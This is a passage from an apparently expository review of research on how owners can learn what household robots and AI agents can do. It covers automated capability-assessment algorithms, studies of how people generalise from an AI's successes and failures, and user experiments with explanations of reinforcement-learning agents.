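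Three candidates make three pairs, so 30 slots take at most 90 such questions, not counting repeats. The algorithm must repeat a question from another starting state if the robot couldn't carry it out. Finding a state where a capability works at all could take exponentially long, though it didn't in the experiments.

QACE can narrow down 206 trillion descriptions with ninety questions only because it assumes that each capability has a plain list of conditions that must all hold. This format can't express a condition like "the arm is empty or the item is small", or a failure confined to one arbitrary block of situations, like those in Wu and colleagues' impossibility result.

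### Estimating the probabilities

Once QACE has identified the possible outcomes, it estimates their probabilities by counting. Each capability in the café comes up in at least ten questions, one for each of its slots, and the robot attempts each question five times, for a total of at least 50 attempts. If 35 of 50 attempts end with the robot holding the item, 10 with a flat battery and 5 with nothing changed, the estimates are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

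Fifty attempts give only a rough estimate. The usual 95% margin of error around 0.7 is about 13 percentage points. An outcome with a 1% chance of occurring in each attempt has a 61% chance of never occurring in 50, and the description would then omit it. If that outcome is a smashed plate, the omission matters more than the margin of error. Simulated attempts require few resources, so the obvious remedy is to run more of them.

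Verma and colleagues prove two theorems about the description QACE produces. A description is *sound* if the robot can produce every result in it, and *complete* if it contains every result the robot can produce. The first theorem applies to the description before QACE adds probabilities. That description is sound if all its predicates are needed to express how the robot truly behaves, and also complete if it includes every needed predicate. The second theorem is that the probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of attempts grows without limit, provided that the set of predicates is complete and the outcomes are *identifiable*. Outcomes are identifiable if there is at least one starting state from which an observer can tell them apart. For example, if a clumsy pick-up sometimes knocks the dishwasher door open, nobody can detect this in trials where the door was already open.

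The experiments covered five simulated systems: a café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, an emergency responder and a lift controller. Verma and colleagues measured *variational distance*, the average gap between the probability the description assigns to a result and the true probability. QACE brought this distance close to zero in every case. QACE learned from one problem with at most seven objects, and the test problems had twice as many.

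Verma and colleagues also compared QACE with GLIB on four of the five systems. GLIB is an existing method that learns by setting the agent distant goals and observing what happens as it pursues them. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that the better-performing version of GLIB needed to reach its own best accuracy. QACE also finished sooner on three of the four systems, while GLIB did marginally better on the warehouse robot. GLIB wasn't designed to examine somebody else's agent, so Verma and colleagues had to adapt it, but they knew of no closer method to compare with QACE.

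The near-zero error is less impressive because four of the five systems were planning programs from standard benchmarks, which already describe actions in the form QACE searches for, as lists of conditions and probabilities of outcomes. The café robot was a harder test because its simulator tracks continuous positions and angles, though its predicates came from its own planning software. None of the five was a neural network that had learned its behaviour from data.

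### Questioning learned systems

In *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023) set out to discover unnamed capabilities whose outcomes depend on chance. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues presented a fuller method in December 2025, in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*. They question agents that include a policy trained by reinforcement learning and several language models.

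The descriptions can include conditions joined by "or", and different outcomes under different conditions. For example, if a robot that cleans a room has the vacuum cleaner, and is either charged or already at the charger, there are three possible results: the room ends up clean and the battery flat (probability 0.5), the room ends up clean and the robot is back at the charger (0.25), or the room stays dirty and the battery goes flat (0.25). From this, an owner can see that there is a 75% chance of a clean room and a 75% chance of a flat battery.

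The algorithm, PCML, starts with random movements in the simulator and treats each resulting change as something the agent might be able to achieve on purpose. It then keeps two models of the agent. Suppose the robot has cleaned the hall from three states and failed from two others. In the *pessimistic* model, cleaning the hall works only from those three states, while in the *optimistic* model it works from every state except the two where it failed. PCML next gathers evidence where the models disagree, because it has none there yet.

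PCML chooses each question by Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method that Lu and colleagues' system explains to users. The search looks for a series of commands for which the two models' predicted results differ as much as possible. The agent carries out the commands 25 times, PCML updates both models, and the process repeats until time runs out or 20 questions in a row reveal nothing new. PCML then gives the user the pessimistic model.

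The descriptions revealed some odd behaviour. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, controlled an agent in a small grid with locked doors and a key. When sent to the north-west corner, it arrived 10% of the time and tended to pick up a key and open a door unnecessarily. It fetched the blue key 80% of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose skills for a simulated robot arm. It succeeded in putting a green block on a yellow one in about 6% of attempts, and picked up the whole tower in 40%. When the two blocks were close together, the object detector often misidentified the yellow one as the green one.

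Newer models have overtaken these small ones, so the success rates are a poor guide to robots on sale now. The form of the findings is more interesting. "It fails to fetch the key when it starts right beside it" describes a limit that an owner would never think to test, and a success rate averaged over all starting points would not show it.

In the grid, PCML's variational distance was about 60% lower than that of a baseline that gave random commands. With the simulated arm it was only about 20% lower, because the arm's behaviour varied so much that choosing commands carefully helped little. In a block-stacking problem, the random method needed 19 times as many commands as PCML to reach the same accuracy.

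Before scoring the descriptions, however, Bramblett and colleagues removed every rule under which the agent always failed, along with every capability it never achieved. The scores therefore don't measure how well the method describes the conditions under which the agent is certain to fail, and an owner would especially want to know those conditions. The paper also reports no user study, so it is unknown whether people can follow descriptions with so many branches.

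The guarantees resemble those of QACE. If the vocabulary can express the agent's true behaviour and every possible result has been observed at least once, the two models can agree only if both are correct. Nobody can verify the second condition from the data. Twenty uninformative questions in a row suggest that little is left to find, but a rare accident may still be missing.

Bramblett and colleagues also tried to generalize their findings about particular objects into rules about kinds of object, but the rules predicted poorly. The grid agent could fetch the key from some parts of the board but not from others with the same connections. If household robots behave like this, a description that the couple get for their own wine glasses may not hold for a guest's. Another problem is that an agent's preferences can look like limits. One planner always put block A on block C if C was free and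 otherwise on block B, although either would have worked. Bramblett and colleagues say that distinguishing such preferences from real limits is an open challenge.

### From the simulator to the kitchen

QACE can in principle question a real robot when mistakes are harmless, but PCML depends on a simulator that can return to any earlier state, which a real kitchen can't do once a glass has broken. Using PCML on a real robot would also take too long. Its last 20 questions alone, which reveal nothing new, require 500 runs. At five minutes each, those runs would take the robot about 42 hours, and somebody would have to put everything back between runs.

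So the manufacturer or an independent tester would have to do the questioning. The paper on capability discovery argues that developers could offer access to a simulator while keeping their software private, and that this would help regulators too. The resulting description applies to the simulated robot in the simulated kitchen. If wet glasses slip in the real gripper but not in the simulated one, the description will be wrong about wet glasses, and more questioning in the simulator will not correct it.

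All these methods also assume that the algorithm can tell which predicates are true at every moment. A simulator supplies this information directly, but in a home it has to come from cameras and other sensors. If the software mistakes a half-shut dishwasher door for an open one, it will record that the robot sometimes fails with the door open, and the description will omit the real condition, which is that the door must be fully open.

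The vocabulary may be the most serious limitation. For example, a robot might pick up dry glasses 90% of the time and wet ones 50% of the time. If half the test glasses are wet and the vocabulary has no word for "wet", the algorithm reports a 70% chance of success, which is too low for dry glasses and too high for wet ones. An owner who washes up by hand, and so gives the robot mostly wet glasses, will see it fail more often than the reported figure suggests. The theorem on probabilities doesn't apply here because it requires the complete set of predicates.

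Learned policies make this worse, because what affects them may not correspond to any everyday word. Grant and colleagues' robot dropped its can of soup on the floor after they moved the basket five centimetres, even though "the basket is on the table" was true before and after the move. A list of predicates could include exact positions, but then the descriptions would no longer be in everyday words.

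### Learning the user's words

Verma and colleagues leave the choice of words to other researchers because they consider it a separate problem. Participants in their study with the Zelda-like game had little trouble with most of the plain English terms it used, but people already agree on what words like "key" and "next to" mean. Household terms can be harder to settle. A couple may disagree about when a kitchen counts as tidy, and they are even more likely to disagree with a manufacturer.

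*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that explains an agent's choices using concepts supplied by users. The system trains a classifier for each concept from examples of states where it does and doesn't apply. It then uses these concepts to explain why the agent didn't take an alternative the user had in mind. For instance, the explanation might be that a condition for one of the alternative's steps doesn't hold, or that the alternative scores worse under the agent's cost function. The researchers tested the method on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, and ran user studies on whether people found the explanations useful.

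This lets people keep their own words, but they have to supply examples. A classifier can also be wrong, and its mistakes then carry into every description that uses the concept. Verma and colleagues mention the alternative of teaching users a fixed vocabulary, as tutoring software does for school physics. That would suit a factory better than a home. Neither solution helps much when the policy responds to something that nobody has noticed. For example, an owner can't supply examples of "basket five centimetres too far left" before suspecting that the basket's position matters.

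### Reassessment after an update

A software update can make a description out of date, but repeating the whole assessment is wasteful if only one capability has changed. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents a method that starts from the old description and a small set of observations of the changed agent. The method uses the observations to decide which questions to ask, then corrects the description from the answers. In the paper's evaluation, this took significantly fewer questions than learning everything again, and the new descriptions were highly accurate.

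If the robot needed an open dishwasher door before an update and somebody later sees it open the door itself, that contradicts the old description and is a good place to start asking questions. A decline is harder to notice. If the update has made the robot worse with stemmed glasses but it hasn't handled one since, no observation contradicts the old description. Nayyar and colleagues guarantee only that the description is correct with respect to the observations, not that it is correct about everything the robot does. An owner would therefore be wise to have the robot do its important jobs after an update, so that any changes in them can be observed.

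The method also assumes that chance doesn't affect the outcomes of the agent's actions. Nayyar and colleagues leave actions with chance outcomes to future work. They would also like to predict when so much has changed that starting from scratch is better.

### Explaining only what the user has wrong

Even a correct and current description may be too long to read. A robot with 40 capabilities and six conditions for each would have 240 conditions, most of which the couple already know or will never need. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues propose explaining only the differences between the user's model and the robot's.

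Suppose a robot follows a plan that is the best available according to its own model of what it can do, but looks foolish according to the user's model of what the robot can do. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the plan the best one there too. The aim is usually to find the smallest such set.

If the couple believe the robot can carry two plates at once, they will wonder why it makes two trips to the dishwasher. It does so because its arm must be empty before it can pick anything up. With that one correction they can understand the whole plan, so they don't need to hear about the charger or the door.

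Model reconciliation needs M_R in explicit form, which a neural network doesn't provide. Verma and colleagues suggest that QACE could produce a description for existing explanation methods to use. Any mistakes in the description would then appear in the corrections too. If the description wrongly lists full charge as a condition for lifting a plate, the couple may be told that this is the reason for a delay.

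The smallest explanation also corrects only the mistakes that affect whether the current plan looks sensible. The couple may have another mistaken belief, that the robot can handle crystal. If tonight's plan involves only plates, the explanation won't correct that belief. They could receive a correct explanation every evening for a year and still hand the robot crystal. To prevent this, the robot would have to look for disagreements about jobs that haven't come up yet, much as PCML looks for disagreements between its two models.

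That requires M_H, the user's model of the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues' method takes this model as given, but Norman found that people's models of their devices are incomplete and change as they forget. It would be tedious for the couple to fill in 30 slots about the café robot, and infeasible for them to answer questions about 240 conditions. A practical system would have to guess what they believe from what they have seen the robot do.

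## What people infer from watching a machine succeed and fail

Most of what the couple believe about their robot will come from watching it. They see it do a few jobs, notice which go wrong, and draw conclusions about jobs it hasn't tried. Researchers have studied this by showing people a machine's successes and failures without any explanation, then asking them to predict what it will do next or bet money on it.

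### Learning where a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's *error boundary* as a function that separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. The user's mental model is another function, which separates the cases where the user trusts the system from the rest. When the two functions differ on a case, the user either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

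The researchers built an assembly-line game to test how well people learn an error boundary. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes went past, and the player had to say whether each was defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer. The player could accept it, or press a button that supplied the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting paid only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could only learn in which cases Marvin failed.

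For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began overriding Marvin on small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones. The player didn't work out that colour made no difference until around round 45, about halfway through the game. An owner might go through the same stages with a robot that breaks a wine glass and later a champagne flute, before realising that it can't handle glasses with stems.

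Each version of the game had 25 paid players. Players earned more when Marvin's failures followed one two-part rule, such as "red and square", than when the failures followed two such rules joined by "or". Earnings generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, because players had more possible rules to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's failures also mattered. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on others, the share of players making the best choice still rose towards 100%, although players found Marvin harder to trust. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed close to 50%.

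Caution may explain some of that last result. When Marvin failed 15% of the time outside the rule, accepting its advice there earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never failed there, so players had little reason to accept. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying. That probably removed some who tried but never found the rule, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

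Bansal and colleagues point out that a consistent failure can look random when cases that differ for the system look the same to the user. An owner who hadn't noticed that the basket had moved, for example, would think that Grant and colleagues' household robot dropped its soup for no reason. Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate system if its errors are simpler and more consistent. Evidence for this advice is still limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

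### When an update moves the failures

A user who has learned a system's error boundary can lose the benefit when the system is updated. In a companion experiment, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that even when an update makes the system more accurate, the person and the system can do worse together if the update introduces errors in cases where the user had learned to trust the system. They measure an update's *backward compatibility* as the percentage of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right.

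Suppose the couple's robot succeeds at 80 of 100 kitchen jobs and fails at the 20 that involve stemmed glasses. The couple know this and wash those glasses by hand. An update teaches the robot to handle stems, but it now fails at 10 of the 80 jobs it used to do well. Its success rate has risen from 80% to 90%, and its backward compatibility is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

Under the payoffs in Marvin's game, the old robot earned the couple 320 cents. If they give the new robot the same 80 jobs, they gain 280 cents from the 70 that succeed and lose 160 from the 10 that fail, which leaves 120 cents. If they knew exactly where the new robot fails, they would earn 360. The better robot is therefore worth less to them than the old one until they learn its new limits, which may require letting it break some bowls.

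### From one answer to another

Marvin's players saw dozens of cases of a single task, but an owner often has to predict how a machine will do on a new task after watching it do a different one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to do this the *human generalization function*. It takes one question and the system's answer to it, and returns the person's belief that the system will answer another question correctly.

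The survey tested people's inferences about language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and then revised the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 sets of test problems in subjects from law to arithmetic.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, should hardly affect what they expect in arithmetic. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to look for pairs that did change people's estimates. Which pairs did so was fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, a small language model trained on the survey correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for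 a formula that used only whether the first answer was right. The trained model also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

People can make reasonable inferences about a machine and still be wrong. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model correctly tracked which positions the players in a football match held after swapping places, but then got an almost identically worded problem wrong. It also solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

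Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can be worse for its users than a less capable one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics, including single-variable calculus, and end up with more wrong answers than a user of the first model.

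They also argue that this happens with real models when mistakes have serious consequences. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations, as simulated by the small language model, matched the models' answers. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure it would be right. In the second case, though, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model only 0.392. That score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong, and their simulated confidence on those questions was a little over 60% for all eight models. The scores also come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so they are weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The individual failures are better evidence that success on one task can mislead people about a similar one.

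### Expecting machines to struggle where people do

People may be using a theory of human ability to make these inferences. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe a mental model in which each person or machine has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty. Success at a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure at an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. This works well for school tests. The mistake comes from using human difficulty to judge a machine, which the paper calls *human projection* and writes as

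perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × machine difficulty,

where λ runs from 0 for a person who doesn't project at all to 1 for one who judges the machine entirely by human standards.

To test this, they gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right, and the problems that people found hard were no harder for it. But participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and only about 65% of the hardest. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by ten percentage points, participants' confidence in ChatGPT fell by about three points, while their confidence in a randomly chosen person fell by more than six.

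Participants also updated their beliefs as the theory predicts. Seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised their expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one. Seeing it fail at an easy problem lowered them more than seeing it fail at a hard one, although this effect was about half as large. In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that developers might train systems with this in mind, since some mistakes damage trust more than others.

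Projection persisted despite long experience. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned the result each time. The AI succeeded on 66% of problems of either colour, while the person succeeded on 78% of one colour and 23% of the other. The best policy was to give the first colour to the person and the second to the AI. However, when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. They seem to have reasoned that if the AI beat the person on the hard problems, it must also do so on the easy ones.

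Projection can also make people reject a good system. In a field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents, Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot that was usually helpful. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but only some were misunderstandings a person might have. When asked which car seat to buy, for example, the chatbot might make a humanlike mistake and explain where to install one, or a stranger mistake and recommend brands of baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of a set of articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones.

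Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find the expected effect of task difficulty on use. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, and the failures were among either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail at easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than people who had seen it fail at hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

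This result isn't conclusive, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 cents or more. Easy failures also did slightly more harm to people's general expectations of AI. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people dislike being unable to predict a tool, and that both patterns in their experiment were easy to see. A calculator's inability to hold a conversation, for example, doesn't make people distrust it. If the suggestion is right, an owner could get used to a robot that irons beautifully but can't open a drawer, as long as it fails to open drawers every time.

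People also expect machines to choose as they would themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants expected this of AI about as much as of other people, but their predictions about other people were considerably more accurate. So an owner who always puts wine glasses on the top rack may assume that the robot will too.

### Experiments with robots

Studies of robots show similar patterns of inference. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), Soh, Xie and colleagues had 32 people watch a real robot, Fetch, in a laboratory furnished like a studio apartment. The robot either picked up and placed objects, such as a plastic cup or a lemon, or drove around the room. Each person watched it either succeed at two tasks or fail at both, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do those tasks and others they hadn't seen.

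Trust spread mainly to similar tasks. After the demonstrations, people's trust in the robot at an unseen task differed from their trust in it at the observed task by an average of 0.28 points when the tasks were of the same kind, compared with 1.78 points when the unseen task was of the other kind. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because the can was shaped like a soda bottle. People who saw the robot succeed at a hard task also trusted it with easier ones, but seeing it succeed at an easy task raised their trust in it at harder tasks much less. Soh and colleagues found the same patterns in a separate experiment with a simulated self-driving car.

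Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) surveyed 400 people for *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, separating what people think a robot can do from what they think it is trying to do. Participants watched a simulated drone search for targets and then decided whether to let it make maps and fight fires. Mapping needed the same skill as searching (taking photographs in various weather conditions) but involved different priorities. Firefighting needed a different skill but the same willingness to take risks. The results suggest that when people judge a robot on a new task, they draw separately on their beliefs about its skill and its priorities. Overall trust in the drone wasn't enough to predict whether someone would let it do a given job.

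Neither experiment can show whether people's inferences about new tasks were right, because programmers had scripted Fetch's successes and failures in advance, and participants never saw how the drone's mapping or fire-fighting turned out. The experiments show which way beliefs spread from one task to another, while the language-model studies compare beliefs with what a system did. A robot study that did both with a learned policy would be much more useful to owners. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how people update their beliefs between very different tasks as relatively underexplored, even for AI systems in general.

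### Bodies and voices

People guess a robot's abilities from its looks before it has done anything. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared people's expectations of three robots that looked human to different degrees, and found that appearance affected the abilities people saw in them. It also cites earlier work in which particular features, such as a face or limbs for handling things, led people to credit a robot with different mental capacities. The paper suggests that very humanlike robots could use less humanlike explanations, so that people don't overestimate the robots' mental capacities.

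According to research summarised in *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* (2019), humanlike design leads people to expect the wrong things of voice assistants, and they adjust their expectations after using them. Misjudging a voice assistant usually means only having to repeat a question, but an owner who misjudges a robot's grip could end up with a broken glass before learning to adjust.

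The clearest evidence that humanlike presentation leads to worse decisions comes from Dreyfuss and Raux, who tested an AI without a body. In a second version of their 60-decision experiment, they removed the AI's name and typing effect and described it as a "black box". The share of participants who gave it all the work fell from 34% to 15%, and the share who divided the work correctly rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

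A robot's arm may also mislead people by how it moves. *How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022) describes a review of 35 papers in which researchers at MIT and Harvard, led by Serena Booth, apply two theories of how people learn concepts. In one, *analogical transfer*, people understand something new by comparing it with something familiar. If a robot's arm looks like a human arm, they will use what they know about human arms to predict what it will do. They might expect it to feel a glass slipping and tighten its grip, though it may have no sense of touch. Booth argues that people will struggle to form an accurate mental model if such an arm doesn't move like a human one.

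The review's other theory, *variation theory*, holds that people learn a concept through repetition, contrast, generalization and variation. Watching a robot load the same plates every evening provides only repetition. People also need to see it work in different surroundings and make mistakes, which Booth told Zewe is very rare in studies of people and robots. This supports showing owners carefully chosen examples. The review's recommendations were untested when it came out, and Booth planned to rebuild some of the earlier experiments to see whether the theories improved learning.

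### From a shirt to a towel

Suppose the couple see their robot fold a shirt and infer that it can fold a towel. This would be a safe inference about a person, because a towel is easier. We can use Dreyfuss and Raux's mental model to quantify it. Suppose the couple think the robot is equally likely to be a good folder or a poor one. A good folder succeeds with 90% of shirts and 99% of towels, and a poor one with 10% of shirts and 50% of towels. At first, they should expect it to succeed with about 75% of towels. Seeing it fold one shirt well raises the chance that it is a good folder to 90%, and the expected success rate with towels to 94%. The reverse inference is weaker, since seeing it fold a towel first would raise the expected success rate with shirts only from 50% to 63%. Soh's participants similarly generalised more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than from easy to hard.

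All of this assumes that the robot uses one folding ability for both jobs, but a policy trained by imitation may not have such an ability. It may have learned to move the gripper relative to the collar and sleeves, and a towel has neither. Suppose instead that the robot folds towels successfully 95% of the time if its training included them and 20% of the time if it didn't, and that the couple think there is a 60% chance that it did. They should then expect a 65% success rate. Seeing the robot fold a shirt should raise their estimate only if it makes towel training more likely, for example because a company that recorded people folding shirts probably recorded them folding towels too.

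The inference that a robot that can fold a shirt can also fold a towel is sound if the training covered both jobs, or if both rely on movements that the policy has learned to make with many kinds of cloth. Owners can't reliably judge this by how similar the jobs seem. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) pairs closing an oven door with making toast as similar tasks. A person can see why, but the two may require quite different movements. If the robot ignores the word "shirt" and folds whatever is on the table in the same way, asking it to fold a towel won't change how it moves.

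One success is weak evidence even about shirts. By the calculation behind the rule of three, it rules out only failure rates above 95%. The couple would learn more by trying the same shirt inside out, then a darker shirt, and then the towel.

Someone who has watched a robot fold a shirt can let it try a towel, since a badly folded towel does almost no harm. If the robot makes a mess of the towel, they may be tempted to decide that it can't fold and that the shirt was luck. Giving it a few more shirts would test that conclusion better than the towel did.

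## Experiments with explanations of an agent's decisions

Watching a robot fold a shirt doesn't show what its movements depended on. If the couple knew that the robot was following the collar and sleeves, they would expect trouble with a towel. Researchers in *explainable reinforcement learning* try to show users what an agent's decisions depend on, but they have built far more methods than they have tested on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers in the field, of which only 16 included a user study.

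### Saliency maps and reward bars

A program can make a *saliency map*, which highlights what most affected a decision, by changing something in the input, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. For example, it could replace a wine glass with a tumbler in a household robot's input to find out how much the stem matters. If the output changes a lot, the program colours the glass brightly. The map shows that the stem matters, but not whether it makes the robot more or less likely to pick up the glass.

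*Reward decomposition* gives more of the reason. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning estimate a value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward they can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and choose the action with the highest value. If the designer can sort rewards into types, the agent can learn a separate value Q_c for each type *c*, and these add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

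Suppose the robot's estimates for racking a wine glass are 9 points for clean dishes and −5 for breakages, a total of 4. Leaving the glass on the counter is worth 3, with nothing lost to breakages, so the robot racks the glass. The totals alone don't show that it expects to break glasses fairly often, but a separate bar for each type of reward does.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had not studied computer science or AI. The agent played a simple strategy game. At each turn it had to attack one of four objects, and it gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damaging friends. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one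 saw both and one saw neither. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. The two explanations seem to have helped people notice different things. The agent wrongly expected to lose points for damaging friends even when it was attacking enemies. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random, and its estimates still reflected those losses. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

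The explanations helped people much less in predicting the agent's decisions. No group got better over the 14 decisions, and the results varied greatly from one decision to the next. For four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. For three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, the simple rule that the agent attacks the enemy with the lowest health gave the right answer, while some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen.

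Six types of reward and four possible targets make 24 bars for each decision, and the researchers computed five saliency maps for each bar. People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A fuller report on the experiment, published in 2020, puts more emphasis on the mental effort of weighing so much information and on the worse predictions.

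When the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. This is discouraging because people can usually predict ordinary moves without help and need explanations mainly for surprising ones.

### Answers to "why" and "why not"

Bars and maps leave users to work out the reason themselves. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), the user proposes a different action and a program explains why the agent didn't choose it. The researchers train a separate model alongside the agent for each source of reward, to estimate how strongly that source affects each state. When a user asks why the robot went down instead of up, the program simulates both routes, compares the estimates along them and writes a sentence explaining, for example,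 that the upper route passes close to the stairs.

They tested this on 81 people. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a green square while avoiding certain coloured shapes, and participants weren't told which shapes were dangerous. They set up the experiment so that everyone's first prediction was wrong. Of the people who then saw an explanation, 86% got both of the next predictions right, compared with 63% of those who saw a heatmap of the agent's estimated values, 67% of those who saw the average value of each route, and 55% of those who saw only what the agent had done. Only the difference between 86% and 55% was statistically significant.

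This test was easy because people only had to learn which shape the agent avoided, and the explanation named it. But many of the facts an owner needs are of this kind, and a sentence like "It keeps away from the stairs" is easier to use than a heatmap.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses *causal chains* to explain choices that make sense only as steps towards something else. The agent in the study played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A researcher first draws a diagram showing which quantities, such as workers, supply depots, army units and enemy buildings destroyed, affect which others. Each arrow corresponds to one of the agent's actions. While the agent trains, a program learns from the agent's experience how much each action changes each quantity.

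To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. It reports only the start and end of the chain, because a full chain might be too long to follow. To explain why the agent *didn't* build barracks, it compares the chains for the two actions and reports the differences. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot and the model's ideal number is three, so the explanation is that more depots would help the agent destroy more enemy units and buildings.

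In the experiment, 120 people watched clips of the game and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. Those who had seen causal explanations got about 68% right, significantly more than the 53% for those who had seen no explanation and the 56% for those who had seen a simpler explanation, which named only the quantities an action was likely to increase. A more detailed version of the causal explanation was not significantly better than no explanation. Participants did slightly worse when they had to combine causal chains from different examples than when they had already seen the whole chain.

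Causal explanations helped people predict the agent better, but did not significantly raise their trust in it or their ratings of how well they understood it.

The method would be harder to apply to a household robot. A designer has to draw the diagram, and any quantity they leave out can't appear in an explanation. The learned equations also have to match the agent's behavior. When Madumal and colleagues used the equations to predict the agent's next action, the predictions were right more than 90% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the walker's continuous movements, and a robot arm also moves continuously.

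### The whole policy as a tree, a program or a text

A designer can give users the whole policy instead of explaining one decision at a time. A *decision tree* is a series of questions that ends in an action. For a self-driving car, the first question might be whether another car is close ahead. If so, the next might be whether the left lane is free. If it is, the car moves left.

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compared four ways of presenting one such tree, which controlled a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each of 231 people saw the tree as a diagram, text, simplified, indented text, or a short computer program. All four versions contained the same information.

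Participants watched short videos of the car and predicted what it would do next, then answered the same four questions again with the explanation to hand. Each time, they also rated their confidence. The score was

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before,

where δ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who got all four wrong at first with a confidence of 0.6, and all four right afterwards with a confidence of 0.8, would score 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6. Confident mistakes count for more than hesitant ones, which makes sense if an owner is more likely to act on them.

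People with the diagram did best. On average, they answered over one more question out of four correctly than people with either text, and they scored about 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the diagram. A manufacturer that chose a format by asking customers which they liked could easily pick one that left them worse at predicting what the product would do.

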